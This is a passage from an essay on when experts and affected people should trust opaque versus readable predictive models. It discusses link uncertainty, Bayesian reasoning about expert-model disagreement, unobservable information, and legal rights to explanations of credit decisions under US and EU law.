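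A better argument for readable models is that what matters to patients is how accurate the doctor is when she uses the model. Suppose a doctor distrusts the opaque model and overrides it in a random half of the cases where they disagree. Her accuracy will be 85%, halfway between her own 80% and the model's 90%. She would do better with a readable model that was right 87% of the time, if being able to read it led her to follow it. Researchers would have to test whether doctors do follow readable models more, and whether they follow them when they should.

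Being able to read a rule also doesn't make it valid. A radiologist can reject a rule based on chest drains because she knows when doctors insert them, but she would have no such knowledge for judging a rule based on S.

### Evidence that connects the model to the world

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that whether a model can help people understand what it makes predictions about, such as a disease, depends mainly on how much independent evidence connects the two. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

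She begins with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1971. He put two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay where up to 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The model showed how segregation could arise from mild preferences. Although anyone could follow its every step, it did not explain why real cities were segregated until researchers found evidence, many years later, that such preferences affected where people moved.

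Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally hard to follow. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand which moles need attention.

The second, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 diseases. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about who will get the disease. Sullivan infers that the network partly relied on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests. She concludes that researchers can use it to form hypotheses but not yet to explain why patients become ill.

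The third network predicted from dating-site photographs whether a person identified as gay or straight, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women given five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also responded to grooming and to the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan argues that since all three networks are equally opaque, opacity cannot explain why people learn so much more from the first.

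Her comparison shows that being able to read a model is neither enough for understanding nor always necessary. However, the skin cancer case assumes that the network uses the relevant parts of a mole's appearance. Evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer does not establish this, because the network might rely on a mark that a doctor has drawn next to a suspicious mole. Sullivan thinks that heat maps and similar tests can reveal enough about a network to rule out such cases, but a heat map might fail to separate the mark from the mole, just as it fails to separate a chest drain from the lung edge beside it.

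For S, a link would mean evidence from outside the model, such as a biological study or a trial, that what S measures is connected to the disease. This evidence would give a hospital a reason, which a track record alone does not, to expect S to work in patients it had not yet tested. But researchers can hardly look for such evidence until they have some idea what S is.

### When the expert and the model disagree

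An expert has to act on a particular case before any of this is settled. In the two-cue example, where S works, the model is right in 69% of its disagreements with the expert, so if she always overrode it, accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. Where S has failed, the expert is right in 80% of their disagreements. She cannot tell from a single disagreement which situation she is in, because it looks the same in both and the model's reported confidence is 69% either way.

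A series of cases is more informative, because the expert and the model disagree in 26% of cases if S works and in 50% if it has failed. Suppose a hospital initially thinks there is a 5% chance that S has failed there and a 95% chance that it works as before. Each disagreement multiplies the odds of failure by 0.50/0.26, or about 1.9, and each agreement multiplies them by 0.50/0.74, or about 0.68.

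| What the hospital has seen | Chance that S has failed |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One disagreement | 9% |
| Five disagreements in 20 cases | 0.4% |
| Ten disagreements in 20 cases | 42% |
| Twenty disagreements in 40 cases | 91% |

If all mistakes are equally serious, the expert should start overriding the model once this chance passes 25%. After one surprising answer she should still follow the model, but after ten disagreements in 20 cases she should go by her own cue until the hospital knows more.

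These figures assume that H still works. If H had become no better than a coin toss while S still worked, the two would also disagree in half of all cases, and overriding the model would be the worst response. An expert who sees more disagreements than usual may blame the model, especially if London is right that professionals overrate their own judgement. Only the correct answers can show which cue has failed, but even a few are informative. If the hospital learned the correct answers in five disagreements and the expert had been right in four, that would be about as strong evidence that S had failed as ten disagreements in 20 cases.

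When the expert and the model disagree, she can often order another test instead of choosing between their answers. Suppose a biopsy always gives the right answer, and she orders one whenever they disagree. At the original hospital, 26% of patients would have a biopsy, and the only remaining errors would be the 2% of cases in which both cues are wrong. At the hospital where S has failed, half the patients would have one, and accuracy would be 90%. She could follow this rule without knowing whether S had failed. But biopsies have costs and risks, and the rule would not catch cases in which she and the model agree on the wrong answer.

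### When the expert knows something the model does not

So far, the model has had all the information that the expert has. In practice, a doctor also talks to the patient, and a judge hears about the circumstances of a crime. Rudin reports that the COMPAS score does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to combine the two, but she suspects that many do not know the score leaves this out.

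Suppose the expert in the two-cue example also has a third cue, F, which is something the patient has told her and is not in the model's data. F is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of those of the other cues. If only F or only H contradicts the model, the odds are still 9 to 1 that the model is right. If both contradict it, which happens in 10% of cases, the odds are 16 to 9 that it is wrong. An expert who overrides the model only when both contradict it will be right 92.8% of the time, which is better than either she or the model could do alone. If she overrides it whenever F contradicts it, her accuracy drops to 80%.

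She also needs to know which information the model has already used. The best classifier for the two-cue task uses H to set its confidence, so a reported 69% already accounts for H pointing the other way. An expert who does not know this might start from 69%, odds of 9 to 4, and count H against the answer a second time. This would give odds of 9 to 16, so she would override the model in every disagreement. Each step of her reasoning would seem sensible, but her accuracy would be 80%.

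*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to tell people about *unobservables*, meaning information that affects the outcome but is unavailable to the model. In earlier interviews, workers who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline were unsure what information their model had, and wanted the software to show them. Another study had found that workers avoided some of the model's errors by using other information, such as what the caller had told them.

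In the experiment, 664 adults in the United States predicted the sale prices of 24 houses in an unnamed town. For each house, they saw a model's prediction and a list of facts, some of which the model did not have. They learned the real price after each of the first 12 houses but not after the last 12. The researchers compared three versions of the task, which differed in how they drew attention to the facts the model lacked.

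Participants who saw reminders while making their predictions were more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but this did not make them more accurate. In all three versions, people working with the model did better than the model alone. For participants with less experience of looking at houses for sale, hearing about the missing information only during training made their predictions worse. Reminders of exactly which facts the model lacked reduced this harm.

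One possible reason is that a person can know a fact is missing without knowing how much weight to give it. In the example with F, the expert needs to know how reliable F is and whether it tends to be wrong in the same cases as S. Also, most participants in the experiment were not experts, and all the information was in a written list. A doctor's impression of a patient is harder to list, which is often why the model does not have it.

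Information that only people have can also distort a model's track record. Holstein and colleagues point out that a child-welfare agency learns what an investigation would find only if a worker decides to start one. If workers based these decisions partly on what callers told them, the cases with known results differ from the rest in ways that the model's data does not record. The usual statistical corrections assume that people had no such extra information. A model could therefore have an excellent record on the cases that workers investigated and still be unreliable on the others.

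### What the person affected must be told

A person affected by a decision may have a legal right to reasons for it, even if the expert who made it was satisfied with the model's track record. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score or to meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

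Under the official comments on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that are factors the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. It must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness, but it does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. A lender whose model relied on S would therefore comply by naming S, and would break the rule if it cited H because H sounded more reasonable.

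The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, applied this to complex models in circulars of 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 circular's example, a model refuses an applicant because of their profession. A lender that told the applicant their income was too low would probably break the law, even though the Bureau's sample form lists that reason. The circulars only interpret existing law, so withdrawing them would not remove the lender's duty.

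The American rule is harder to follow when a model relies on a pattern in thousands of transactions that nobody has managed to describe, because the lender cannot state that pattern as a specific reason. The 2022 circular made clear that a model's complexity is no excuse, so the rule in effect discourages lenders from using a model if they cannot identify the principal reasons for its decisions. This gives borrowers some of the protection that Rudin wants, without requiring the whole model to be readable.

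In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice settled part of this question in case C-203/22. The case concerned a woman who was refused a contract costing about €10 a month by an Austrian mobile phone company, because Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her a poor credit risk.

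The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation also had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the firm considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

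A true but unfamiliar reason can satisfy this ruling if the firm can put it in plain words. It might be enough to say that a different value for S would have changed the result, even if nobody knows why S matters. Citing H would fail because the firm did not apply it. If S has no name, the firm faces the conflict described in the argument that some answers have no good explanation. Describing a change in the data might still work if the pattern consists of items the person would recognise, such as particular payments.

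Rudin has doubts about explaining a decision by giving the smallest change that would have altered it. Telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt does not help anyone allow for information outside the database. The smallest change may also differ from person to person.

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, including for some decisions in which a human also takes part. The right applies to certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring, when the decision significantly affects the person and other EU law does not already provide such a right. If S determined the result, it seems to be one of the main elements, and leaving it out would be hard to defend. But a lender might argue that the only main element of its own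 decision was a low score, and that the Act does not require it to explain the score.

It is also uncertain when people can start using this right. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the duties it imposes for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the main duties but depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so its start date may be open to dispute.

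These rights would not usually help a patient whose doctor relied on an X-ray classifier. The American rules concern credit, and the data protection right does not apply if the doctor really makes the decision. Article 86 covers listed uses, including the triage of emergency patients, but diagnostic devices generally count as high-risk under a different part of the Act, which the right does not cover. The ordinary rules of informed consent therefore mainly determine what the doctor has to tell the patient about the classifier.
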